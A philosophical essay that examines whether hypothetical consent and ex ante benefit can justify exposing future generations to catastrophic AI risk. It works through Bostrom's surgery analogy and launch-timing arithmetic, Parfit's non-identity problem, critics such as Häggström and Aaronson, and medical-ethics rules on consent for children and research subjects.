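# Hypothetical consent and ex ante benefit as justifications for imposing AI risk on future people

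## The claim, the child in surgery, and the people affected

People use hypothetical consent and ex ante benefit to defend exposing others to a risk those others never agreed to take. The argument from hypothetical consent is that they would have agreed if asked. The argument from ex ante benefit is that the risk was a good one for them, given the odds at the time. Doctors reason in both ways about patients who cannot speak for themselves, and the same reasoning extends to artificial intelligence. Some researchers believe that frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems and their successors, could cure most diseases but could also wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it. People not yet born have an enormous stake in the outcome, and nobody can ask for their consent.

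Suppose a child has a heart condition that will kill her in 3 years. A successful operation would give her 60 years, but she has a 20% risk of dying during it. With surgery she can expect 0.8 × 60 = 48 years, against 3 without it. If *p* is the probability that she dies in surgery, her expected years are (1 − *p*) × 60, which equals 3 when *p* is 0.95. Her break-even risk, the probability of disaster at which the gamble is worth as much to her as declining it, is therefore 95%. It is this high because a successful operation gives her twenty times as many years as she would have without it. If it gave her only 6 years, her break-even risk would be 50%.

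Expected years are a crude measure, though. The philosopher Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, even though the flip breaks even in expected years. He allows for this with a standard formula that counts a year added to a long life for less than a year added to a short one. With the curvature he takes from health economics, the value of a life of *L* years is proportional to *L* to the power 0.74. The child's break-even risk then drops from 95% to about 89%, so a 20% risk is still well worth taking.

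Now suppose that her parents agree to the operation and she dies. The operation was bad for her judged by the result, since she lost three years, but it was the best choice anyone could have made for her judged by the odds. Philosophers call a judgement by the odds, before anyone knows the outcome, *ex ante*, and a judgement by what people end up with *ex post*. A person's ex ante interest is what is best for her by the odds. An act can also be bad ex ante and harmless ex post. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, imagines a driver who speeds down a street where a parent is teaching a small child to ride a bicycle, and who hits nobody. The family lost nothing ex post, but Kumar holds that the driver wronged them because of the risk.

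### From the child to the unborn

Put people of the coming centuries in the child's place, and the argument about AI runs as follows.

1. Nobody can ask future people whether they accept the risk that comes with frontier AI.
2. The gamble is good for them in expectation, since the chance of a far better life outweighs the chance of catastrophe.
3. They would therefore accept it if someone could ask them.
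4. So people alive now may take the gamble on their behalf.

Each "therefore" and "so" relies on an assumption. One is that people would accept a good gamble, which is false of anyone who would turn down Bostrom's coin flip with a small bonus added, and he suspects many would. Another is that others may do to people what those people would accept. This is a moral claim, and it looks plausible mainly where asking is impossible. If an adult patient is awake and refuses a promising operation, her refusal settles the matter, whatever the operation would do for her life expectancy. The argument therefore depends heavily on its first premise, that the people affected cannot be asked, and that premise is false of everyone now alive.

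The argument relies on only one of several forms of consent, *hypothetical consent*, which is the consent a person would give if asked under stated conditions, though nobody has asked. *Actual consent* is agreement in advance by the person who bears the risk. *Proxy consent* is agreement by someone authorised to decide for that person, as a parent is for a child. *Subsequent consent* is approval that a person gives afterwards to something done without prior consent.

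*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Häggström (2025), opens with a case of actual consent. A taxi driver, annoyed that a bridge has begun to lift, asks a passenger travelling with two family members whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger declines. Jumping is also against the passenger's ex ante interest, because for someone with 40 years to live, a 1% risk of death is an expected loss of about 146 days, against five minutes saved. So the example doesn't show whether the refusal or the bad odds would make the jump wrong. A better test would be a driver who jumps without asking, to reach a hospital appointment that would add ten years to each passenger's life.

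In *Full speed ahead!*, a later essay on Bostrom's paper, Häggström complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. He does not demand unanimity, which he concedes would amount to a blanket ban, but he thinks it is reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human ability). If the world held such a vote and the majority said yes, most living people would have given actual consent, but people born in 2200 would not have. Anyone defending the risk to them would still have to argue from hypothetical consent or claim that the living vote as their proxies. Parents can sign the consent form for a child in surgery, but it is at best unclear whether any living person or government has comparable authority over people not yet born.

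### Three outcomes

Developing frontier AI could end in roughly three ways. In a success, the systems do what people want and lives become longer, healthier and richer. In an extinction, everyone dies and no generation follows. In a lasting bad outcome, some people survive and have children, but humanity permanently loses most of what it might have had, perhaps because a tyranny cannot be overthrown or because people no longer control the systems that run their world. The term *existential catastrophe* covers both extinction and the lasting bad outcome.

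The outcome in which some people survive should be considered separately from extinction. Bostrom, who is concerned with people now alive, thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with those of its makers) would kill everybody, and he allows that his probability of doom could stand for the fraction of the population that dies. A living person faces the same risk of death whether there is a 20% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that a randomly chosen fifth of humanity dies. But the two prospects are very different for anyone interested in later generations, because extinction leaves no descendants, while the loss of one person in five leaves billions of people who could have children.

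### Why delay changes who is born

The argument from the child wrongly treats "future people" as a fixed set of individuals. Who will exist depends partly on what we do now, a point Parfit (1984) made famous in *The Non-Identity Problem*.

His simplest case concerns a girl of 14 who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start in life, with lasting effects, although his life is well worth living. If she had waited several years, she could have given her first child a much better start, but that would have been a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Most people who think about the case believe that she should have waited. They tend to explain this by saying that her decision was bad for her child, but it was not, because he would never have existed if she had waited.

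Three claims here cannot all be true: what is bad must be bad for someone, the girl's decision was bad for nobody (leaving aside its effects on herself and on others), and the decision made things worse. Parfit, who called this puzzle the non-identity problem, rejects the first claim. Others keep it and conclude that the girl did nothing wrong, or look for a sense in which she wronged her child without making him worse off.

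A man in the position of that child, whose mother was 14 when he was born, wrote to *The Times* after a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. He was furious at the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never lived. His early years had been hard, but his life was now good. This is a very clear case of subsequent consent. Parfit takes it as evidence that the objection to the mother's choice cannot rest on a right of her son's, since he could waive it. Parfit still thinks it would have been better if she had waited, because of what she could have done for another child.

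The same thing happens to whole populations. Parfit regards it as uncontroversial that anyone not conceived within a month of their actual conception date would never have existed. The margin is probably much narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, even a split-second delay would very probably let a different sperm cell reach the egg. Economic policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and these changes spread. Parfit estimates that after one or two centuries, nobody in the community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. He asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. A choice between racing ahead with AI and holding it back seems at least as disruptive.

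If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, Parfit says that the careless person harmed the child, supposing the same child would otherwise have walked there unhurt. The difficulty arises when the act also determines who will exist. With AI, it may also determine how many people will exist, since extinction would leave none. Parfit proposes that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. He says explicitly that this principle does not cover cases where the numbers differ.

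### Four groups in place of one patient

People fall into four groups according to the conditions under which they exist. The first three outcome columns below show the possible results of the gamble, and the last shows what happens if nobody takes it now.

| Group | AI soon: success | AI soon: extinction | AI soon: lasting bad outcome with survivors | AI delayed or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
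| People alive now | Live on, perhaps much longer and better | Die | Some may die; the rest live on in worse conditions | Live and die much as people do today |
| People born only if AI comes soon and goes well | Exist, with very good lives | Never exist | Never exist | Never exist |
| People born only if AI is delayed or stopped | Never exist | Never exist | Never exist | Exist, with lives like today's or better |
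| People born after a catastrophe that leaves survivors | Never exist | Never exist | Exist, with poor lives that may still be worth living | Never exist |

In a table with a row for each person and a column for each outcome, the child's row would show 60 years of life if the surgeon succeeds, death if he fails, and 3 years if he never operates. People alive now are in roughly her position. Bostrom limits his own comparison with heart surgery to them and explicitly sets aside possible future generations. Every other row belongs to a possible future person, who would have a life in exactly one of the outcomes.

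That makes it hard to say what the gamble's odds are *for* the people in those rows. Someone who is born only if the gamble succeeds was never in danger of dying in an extinction, because her parents would not have conceived her in that case. The 80% or 90% chance of success was no benefit to someone born after a catastrophe, because a success would have benefited other people instead. And people who would be born only if AI is delayed would not exist after either a success or an extinction. The second premise, that the gamble is good for future people in expectation, depends on adding up gains and losses across these rows as if they belonged to one life.

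A defender might reply that bringing someone into a good life benefits that person, so a success at least benefits the people it brings into being. Parfit thinks this view is defensible, but that it is equally defensible to deny it on the ground that never existing would not have been worse for them. If the defender is right, however, the people who would have been born under a delay have also lost a benefit, as have all the descendants whom an extinction prevents, and the child's parents had no such losses to consider.

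The table simplifies. Children conceived next month will mostly be the same children whatever anyone decides about AI this year, so they belong with people alive now. Children conceived because AI went ahead, but before anyone knows how it turned out, are harder to place. They face the risk themselves and may die young in a catastrophe, but unlike the child in surgery, they would not have existed without the gamble.

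One can restore a single patient to the argument by describing her loosely, as "whoever is living in 2200". Kumar does something like this, specifying the risk in terms of the class of people who will live in the further future, whichever individuals they turn out to be. Parfit warns about such descriptions. A general can always make his the winning side by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, but only the first takes skill. Similarly, AI might make "the people of 2200" better off by improving the lives of particular people or by causing other, luckier people to exist in their place. The loose description also leaves the risk of extinction out of the surgeon's calculation, because if humanity is extinct by 2200, it describes nobody. The people of 2200 can live after a success or after a catastrophe with survivors, but they can never be in the position of a patient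 who dies in surgery.

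## The case that the risk is worth taking for those who bear it

Of the four groups in the table, only people alive now stand to gain or lose from the gamble in the way the child in surgery does. Bostrom defends taking the risk for their sake. He argues that even people who think catastrophe is quite likely should want superintelligence fairly soon, if they are thinking about their own lives.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

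Opponents of rapid AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing worth having. Bostrom replies that nobody alive is healthy in the relevant sense, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will die within decades. He instead compares our situation to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live several more months. Her risk of a fatal heart attack is small on any one day but accumulates over time. An operation is far more dangerous on the day it is performed, but if it works, she gains many years in better health.

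Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares maintain that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. The two cases differ because in the second, people die one at a time and leave children behind. But someone who cares only about how long she herself will live need only compare her life expectancy in each case.

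In his first estimate, Bostrom gives the average living person 40 more years without superintelligence, roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded down. With superintelligence, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, a person can expect 1/0.0007 more years, or about 1,400. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, each person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years with a launch and 40 without it. These are equal when 1 − *x* = 40/1,400, so the break-even risk is about 97%.

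The result does not depend much on the figure of 1,400 years, which looks extravagant. If success brought 400 years, the break-even risk would still be 90%.

The general version allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly risk of death before superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, so that she can expect 1/*m*₀ or 1/*m*₁ more years. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once then raises her quality-adjusted life expectancy if

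*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after success were twice as good as well as 35 times as long, the break-even risk would rise only from 97% to 98.6%, because it is already close to 100%. Quality matters much more when the gain in years is modest. If ageing turns out to be incurable and success adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would be 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good. For a person who values extra years at the diminishing rate that Bostrom takes from health economics, the 33% falls to about 26%. So someone who puts the risk at 20% can accept his conclusion without believing in thousand-year lives, though she must believe that success would add a couple of decades for people like her.

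### How long to wait

Besides launching today or never launching, AI developers could wait while researchers make the systems safer, as a patient can sometimes wait for a better surgeon. But some of the people who would have gained from an earlier launch would die in the meantime.

Bostrom models this by supposing that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed fraction each year. His rule of thumb is to wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* is the rate at which the risk is shrinking, and then launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch threshold is 18.6%. Starting from a 50% risk, it takes a little over nine years to get there. If the risk halves every year, the threshold is only 3.4%, but the wait is under four years because progress is so quick. If the risk falls by just 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, and people facing a 50%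 risk should launch at once. Slow progress leaves the system dangerous for longer, but it also means that waiting reduces the risk very little while people go on dying at the same rate. With no progress at all, the threshold is 97%, as in the simple calculation.

He then adds complications one at a time. The table shows the results of his formulas for three combinations of starting risk and safety progress. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

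| Assumption added | Break-even risk (launch now or never) | Best delay: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (expected years only) | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
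| Each extra year is worth less than the last | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The second row discounts the future, as many people do when they care less about a good year the further off it is. A 3% discount shrinks 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and the ordinary 40 to about 18, so the prize falls from 35 times the stake to less than twice the stake. But if life after success would be much better than life now, Bostrom finds that impatient people should launch sooner, because each year of delay pushes the good years further away. The last row adds the risk aversion of people who would refuse Bostrom's coin flip, which lengthens the wait somewhat.

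Bostrom concludes that these adjustments shift the answer in predictable directions without overturning it. That fits the third and fourth columns, where the best delay stays between zero and about eleven years, but it fits the last column poorly, where the best delay goes from none to 29 years, back to none, and then to about four. People could reasonably disagree about each assumption behind those jumps, and about whether safety research will reduce the risk by 1% or 10% a year.

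Bostrom's timing model also makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. To get 40 years of remaining life, he gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The actual rate is about 0.8% (62 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion), because most people are young or middle-aged and will die much later. If I put 1% in place of 2.5%, the nine-year wait in the fourth column becomes about 17 years. The simple 97% result is unaffected, since it depends only on the 40-year average.

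Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady pace. Until someone has a system at the level of superintelligence, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have one, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He therefore expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, with the risk falling at a rate of 70% a year, then slower gains for a year or so, and then diminishing returns. He sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On these assumptions it can be worth hurrying to reach the capability, and the best pause usually comes just after it arrives and lasts from a few months to a few years.

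The advice depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom says that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is a few months at most. A developer acting alone could therefore take the shortest of these pauses but not the longer ones, which would need an agreement among rivals or a government order.

Fewer people would die during a delay if medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, a launch 50 years from now might make sense. By contrast, the best delay is shorter if a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a catastrophe and less time to wait for better odds.

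Bostrom considers one exception, the view some people hold that a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add little. On that view the young have the most to lose, and the best delay becomes significantly longer. He suspects that the view reflects the illness and loneliness that often come with old age today, which successful AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

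He says none of this amounts to a policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and a badly handled pause could push development into secret or military projects, let computing power accumulate until progress resumes in a dangerous leap, or turn into a permanent ban.

### A child born next year

All these results cover only people who already exist, since Bostrom leaves possible future generations for later work. In 2003 he argued that, if those generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

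Bostrom's arithmetic also applies to some people who will be born soon. A child born next year, for example, will probably be the same child whatever anyone decides about AI this month. At the world average, she can expect to live 73 years. If success would give her 1,400 years, her break-even risk is 1 − 73/1,400, or about 95%. If it would add only 20 years, her break-even risk is 1 − 73/93, or about 22%, and with Bostrom's allowance for risk aversion it is about 16%.

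The same modest success that justifies a 33% risk for the average living person justifies only a 22% risk for the newborn, because she has more to lose. A 25% risk would be in the interest of her parents' generation, on average, but against hers. The calculation cannot extend much beyond this child, since people born after AI has reshaped the world would not otherwise have lived for 73 years, or at all.

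### What the calculation leaves out

A critic of Bostrom's paper has pressed him on the idea that the probability of doom could stand for the fraction of people who die. Suppose superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen by lottery, and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Everyone's expected years would be the same under a gamble with a 97% chance that everybody dies, so the two are equal on Bostrom's formula. Most people would find the lottery monstrous. But the critic argues that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is worse, because the lottery is certain to leave survivors who could have descendants. So it seems that nobody should accept the gamble unless they would also accept the lottery or care only about themselves.

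Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that launching at that level of risk would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. He added that even a lottery with equal chances leaves people with radically unequal outcomes, and that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from letting technology advance.

The first reply is fair, but the objection also works with a less extreme number. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date in Bostrom's simplest timing model is about nine years away, when the risk is still 32%. The appeal to equality is awkward for him, because a catastrophe that kills everybody is perfectly equal and hardly anyone counts that in its favour. The last reply seems to me the best of the three, but it implies that an act can improve everyone's expected lifespan and still be wrong. In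 that case, the expected lifespans cannot show that launching is permissible.

Another objection is that the operation does not take the patient's own wishes into account. Bostrom answers that the patient still makes the final decision, and that a doctor can help her by working out the odds. Häggström doubts that the odds, as Bostrom presents them, would mean much to her. He guesses that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would say less than 1% or respond rudely to the question. Häggström considers it paternalistic to say that such people are confused about what they really want. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects the kind that offers people radical life extension with a 95% chance that everyone dies.

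His guess isn't based on a survey. A person might refuse because they don't believe in the thousand years, don't want them, or think strangers have no right to make the offer. Better information could change only the first of these reasons, and that disbelief may not be mistaken.

People also care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom considers their concern for living relatives: a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. This doesn't account for people who want humanity to continue after everyone now living is dead. In the discussion that followed the paper, Bostrom granted that people have this wish, and said that it belongs in a separate analysis of how to make extinction least likely. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on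 people of the distant future.

Even a modest wish to protect later generations can change the answer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, launching after nine years gives the average person about 774 expected years. If people would give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait until about year 22, when the risk would be 16% instead of 32%.

Bostrom's calculation also has only two outcomes, a long good life and death. It omits lasting bad outcomes that people survive, such as a tyranny that uses AI to keep everyone else in servitude. If such an outcome were as bad as success is good, and lasted as long, each percentage point of its probability would lower the tolerable risk of death by two points. The model also assumes that everyone shares in success. Someone who expects to be left out, and to live her ordinary 40 years while others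 live for centuries, gains nothing from a launch and should refuse any risk.

Häggström also objects to the paper's restricted scope. He accepts that Bostrom is open about considering only existing people, but regards the statement as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom answer charges of recklessness by saying that his conclusions merely follow from a view he was exploring. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chose to publish first, and dreads policymakers taking the results literally. Bostrom has said that the person-affecting view is not his whole view, and that it is worth working out what each part of a complicated ethics implies, as philosophers routinely do. But he ends the paper by calling surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, and the analogy is appropriate only for people who are already alive.

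### Costs and benefits without a vote

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, holds a position close to the one Bostrom explores. He thinks consent makes sense when an individual agrees to something specific but becomes incoherent when applied to a whole society. He asks whether society consented to agriculture or the industrial revolution, and would rather judge such changes by their costs and benefits. He estimates that, for people alive now, the gains from faster technological and economic progress significantly outweigh the risk of violent disempowerment (AI systems taking control from people by force).

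In an online exchange, someone asked Barnett whether he would change his mind based on the verdict of 100 randomly chosen English speakers who had spent several months studying the question and talking to experts. He doubted it. He argued that people think about large policy questions differently from the way they think about their own lives, so the panel's verdict would not reveal what its members want for themselves. He also thought a few months of study would be too little, and compared the case to vaccine policy, which people rightly leave to trained specialists. He guessed that the panel would keep AI development at roughly its current pace, perhaps slightly slower and with more regulation.

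Barnett's historical examples are weaker than they look. Nobody could have held a vote on agriculture, which spread over thousands of years without anyone knowing where it would lead. By contrast, a few companies are developing frontier AI, their leaders discuss the danger in public, and governments could put the question to voters. The vaccine comparison is weak for a similar reason. Specialists can estimate how likely a vaccine is to cause harm, but how much risk is worth taking for a longer life depends on what people value, and the members of the panel are the experts on that. Barnett does not need an argument from hypothetical consent, because he thinks the benefits are enough to justify the risk. Whether a person's interest can stand in for her consent is a separate question, which medical ethicists have discussed at length.

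### Two per cent, and two per cent again

Others who are fairly relaxed about AI accept far less risk than Bostrom's formulas allow. In his March 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained why the standard story of AI doom did not fully persuade him. According to Häggström, Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of AI-caused extinction that she would accept in return for what AI might bring, and put his own at 2%. His reason was that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and the hope that AI could save us from them is worth that risk.

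Tolerating a 2% risk of doom is different from estimating the risk at 2%, although the number has been used for both. Someone who tolerates 2% but estimates 10% should want AI development to stop. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson noted that his critics thought he had put the probability of doom at 2%. He joked that he had reached the figure by taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his friends who worry about AI might consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might.

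The gap between 2% and 97% arises mostly because Bostrom and Aaronson count different things. Bostrom counts the years of life of people now alive, nearly all of whom will be dead within a century if nothing changes. Aaronson, on Häggström's account, compares the risk of human extinction from AI with the risk from other threats. On that basis, the risk from AI is worth taking only if it is no greater than the amount by which AI reduces the other risks. If other threats had a 3% chance of ending humanity, and successful AI would remove two-thirds of that danger, the break-even risk would be about 2%.

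Häggström gives no threshold of his own, saying only that it lies well below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. He notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a great many for a single product, though he hesitates to rely on calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

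His warning about repeated risks is easier to apply. If a 2% risk of catastrophe is acceptable for one new model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one, and for every rival company's models too. After 10 releases at 2% each, the chance of a catastrophe is about 18%, and after 35 it is more than half. Keeping the total at 2% over 35 releases would mean allowing each one only about 0.06%.

The same point applies to Bostrom's calculation, which assumes a single launch. He acknowledges that the process may be gradual and expects his conclusions to hold in that case. But success can bring the 1,400 years only once, so developers cannot count the full gain in favour of every release. Five releases with a 20% risk each have a total risk of about 67%, which is below the 97% in the first row of the table and above the 61% in the last. The total would be smaller if the releases shared dangers,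 so that one safe release made the next more likely to be safe, or if an early success protected against later failures.

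## When consent may be presumed for someone who cannot give it

An operation that raises a child's expected years of life from 3 to 48 is plainly good for her. Her surgeon could add that she would agree to it if she were old enough to understand, but that may not give him any further reason to operate. If it doesn't, the claim that future people would accept the AI gamble also adds no justification, and the defence of imposing it rests entirely on the claim that the gamble is good for them.

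### Contracts nobody made

John Rawls argued that principles of justice are the ones people would choose if they did not know what position in society they would occupy. In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If someone would have agreed to a rule, her reasons for agreeing may make it fair to hold her to it, but the fact that she would have agreed is not a further reason.

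Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, supports the objection with the case of a man who weeds your garden without asking and then demands $25, because you would have agreed to pay that much if he had asked. Even if he is right, you don't owe him the money, though you would if you had actually agreed.

Stark nevertheless defends hypothetical consent in a more limited role. She thinks it can show that a principle is justified, but cannot license anyone to enforce it. Nobody thinks the rule against harming people applies only to those who have agreed to it, so if a philosopher derives the rule from what ideally reasonable people would choose, it's no objection that nobody ever chose it. Similarly, she argues that the government of Canada may be legitimate, but an American at home doesn't have to obey it. Something more than legitimacy has to connect the person to the institution,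 and Rawls himself relied on a separate duty to support just institutions that apply to us.

Suppose ideal choosers would adopt a principle allowing a small risk of catastrophe in return for large benefits. On Stark's view, this could be a good reason for lawmakers to adopt the principle, but it would not entitle a company to act as though the people it puts at risk had agreed. Stark doesn't discuss risk, but she says that a patient who has every reason to have an operation still does not have it voluntarily if doctors perform it against her will.

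Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives hypothetical consent a larger moral role than this. He imagines two unconscious patients who will die without a blood transfusion. One would consent if she woke up. The other is a Christian Scientist deeply committed, on religious grounds, to refusing transfusions. Neither has consented or refused, and we can suppose that survival would be equally good for both. If only the patient's good mattered, the doctor would have the same reasons in both cases. Enoch is sure that the cases differ morally, but he is not sure that the difference makes the second transfusion wrong.

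Applied to the first patient, Dworkin's objection is that she would consent because she loves her family or is afraid of dying, and those facts already give the doctor reason to save her. Enoch replies that she might have consented for any number of reasons, including blind obedience to doctors or the wish to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor needs to know only that she would have said yes, so her hypothetical consent itself helps justify saving her. Similarly, a biologist can explain something by pointing out that a substance dissolves in water, without saying which physical structure makes it soluble.

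A third patient would also refuse the transfusion if he were conscious, but only because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may go ahead, because the man would be glad to be rid of his fear. A doctor who ignores what the Christian Scientist would have said, however, overrides a faith that is central to who she is. Enoch calls the value at stake *nonalienation*, meaning that people get to live by the commitments they identify with.

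People also care about having the last word, which Enoch calls *sovereignty*. He imagines asking for the salt at dinner and having his daughter refuse to pass it because she is worried about his health. Her refusal doesn't threaten any of his deep commitments, but it is his dinner, and she ought to pass the salt once he insists. She could not justify refusing by saying that he would have decided differently under other conditions. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can protect nonalienation but has no value where sovereignty is at stake.

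People now alive can be asked about AI, so their sovereignty is at stake. Even proof that the gamble on AI would lengthen their lives could not replace their answer. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would happily lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking. Many people might similarly resent having a gamble imposed on them, even one they would have accepted if asked.

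Future people are more like the unconscious patients, since nobody can overrule a decision they have not made. But the doctor can find out what the Christian Scientist would say only because that patient already has commitments. People born in 2200 have none yet, and the ones they develop will depend partly on what happens with AI. We could instead ask what they would accept if they were rational. Enoch suspects, however, that this version of hypothetical consent is the most exposed to Dworkin's objection, since asking what a rational person would accept is already asking what there is good reason to accept. So to claim that people in the distant future would agree to something seems to be claiming little more than that it would be good for them.

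### How medicine decides for children

Doctors face a milder form of this problem whenever they treat a baby. Medical ethics has two standards for patients who can't decide for themselves. Under *substituted judgement*, someone who knows the patient tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Under the *best-interests standard*, the person deciding chooses what is best for the patient. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, follows a standard textbook in holding that substituted judgement works only for patients who were once competent. A woman may know what her comatose husband thought about life support, but nobody knows what a newborn thinks about it. So those who decide for the newborn have to go by her interests, and, as Gunderson notes, consent plays no part in the decision.

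A child's parents sign a consent form for her treatment, but their signature has less authority than an adult's signature on her own form. An adult can refuse a life-saving operation for a bad reason, but parents who do that to their child can expect the hospital to challenge them. Baines (2015), in *Making Medical Decisions for Children*, thinks medical ethics goes wrong when it gives parents' decisions the same respect as an adult's decisions about her own life. He also rejects the best-interests standard. Among the problems he examines are that it is often indeterminate what is best for a child, that doctors may be unsure of her prognosis, and that the standard may be too individualistic. He wants parents and doctors to reach a reasoned agreement about the child's interests, with both sides justifying their choices and neither treated as infallible.

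The rules are much stricter when the child has nothing to gain. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, use the term *net risk* for the part of a study's risk that its possible benefit to the participant does not offset. Most guidelines allow researchers to expose people who cannot consent, such as children and adults with severe dementia, only to minimal net risk or slightly more. Minimal risk usually means no more risk than people ordinarily run in daily life. For adults who cannot consent, international guidelines also require research with slightly more than minimal net risk to have compelling social value. American rules on research with children also have a category with no explicit risk limit, but researchers rarely use it, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services must approve any study in it.

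Two theologians argued in the 1970s over whether researchers may expose children to even these small risks. Paul Ramsey, a Protestant, held in *The Patient as Person* (1970) that parents may agree to treatment, or to research that might help their child, but never to research unrelated to the child's own good, however small the risk. He argued that a child cannot volunteer, so researchers who enrol him for other people's benefit are using him, which wrongs him even if it does him no harm.

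Richard McCormick, a Catholic, answered in 1974 by asking why parents may consent even to treatment. He argued that we can presume a child would want to live and be healthy, because he ought to want those things. McCormick added that people also ought to want to help others when it requires almost no sacrifice, so we can presume the child would agree to research too if the risk is very slight. Ramsey replied that McCormick was treating a small child as if he already had an adult's moral obligations. He also objected that the same argument would let researchers enlist unwilling adults, because they too ought to agree.

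The present rules are closer to McCormick's position than to Ramsey's. His argument also applies better to future people than Enoch's does, because it does not require anyone to know what they will value. A defender of AI development could say that future people ought to be willing to bear some risk so that those now sick can be cured, and that we can therefore presume their consent. But McCormick's argument covers only very small risks. For research on adults who do consent, Segal and Wendler give 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 10,000 as examples of limits reasonable people might set on the risk of death. The 2% that Aaronson would accept for AI is 160 to 200 times as high.

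The defender may answer that these limits apply only to net risk, and that AI offers enormous benefits to the people it endangers. Surgery does offer benefits to the child it endangers, and on Bostrom's assumptions AI does the same for most people now alive. This is doubtful for the unborn, since someone born into a ruined world after a catastrophe never stood to gain from a success. For her, the gamble looks more like research done on a child for other people's benefit than like surgery.

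### Approval after the fact

Parents often defend a decision by saying that the child will thank them later. In 1972, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parental paternalism as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. Rosemary Carter developed this idea into a theory of subsequent consent in 1977, but critics persuaded most philosophers to abandon it.

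In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) tries to revive the idea, and begins by separating consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You may be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for your ruined belongings. Chwang thinks consenting to an act, before or after it happens, means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. By this test, the man who wrote to *The Times* about his teenage mother had not consented to her choice merely by being glad to be alive. Similarly, people with long and happy lives in 2200 could be delighted with what AI had done for them and still say that the developers had no right to take the risk.

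Critics also pointed out that the expected approval may never come, because the person might be struck by lightning first. Chwang replies that prior consent faces the same problem. If we judge a surgeon by the facts, he acts wrongly when someone has tricked him into believing that his patient consented. If we judge him by what he could reasonably expect, he does nothing wrong, and neither does someone who reasonably expected approval that lightning then prevented. In both cases, the expectation must be strong enough.

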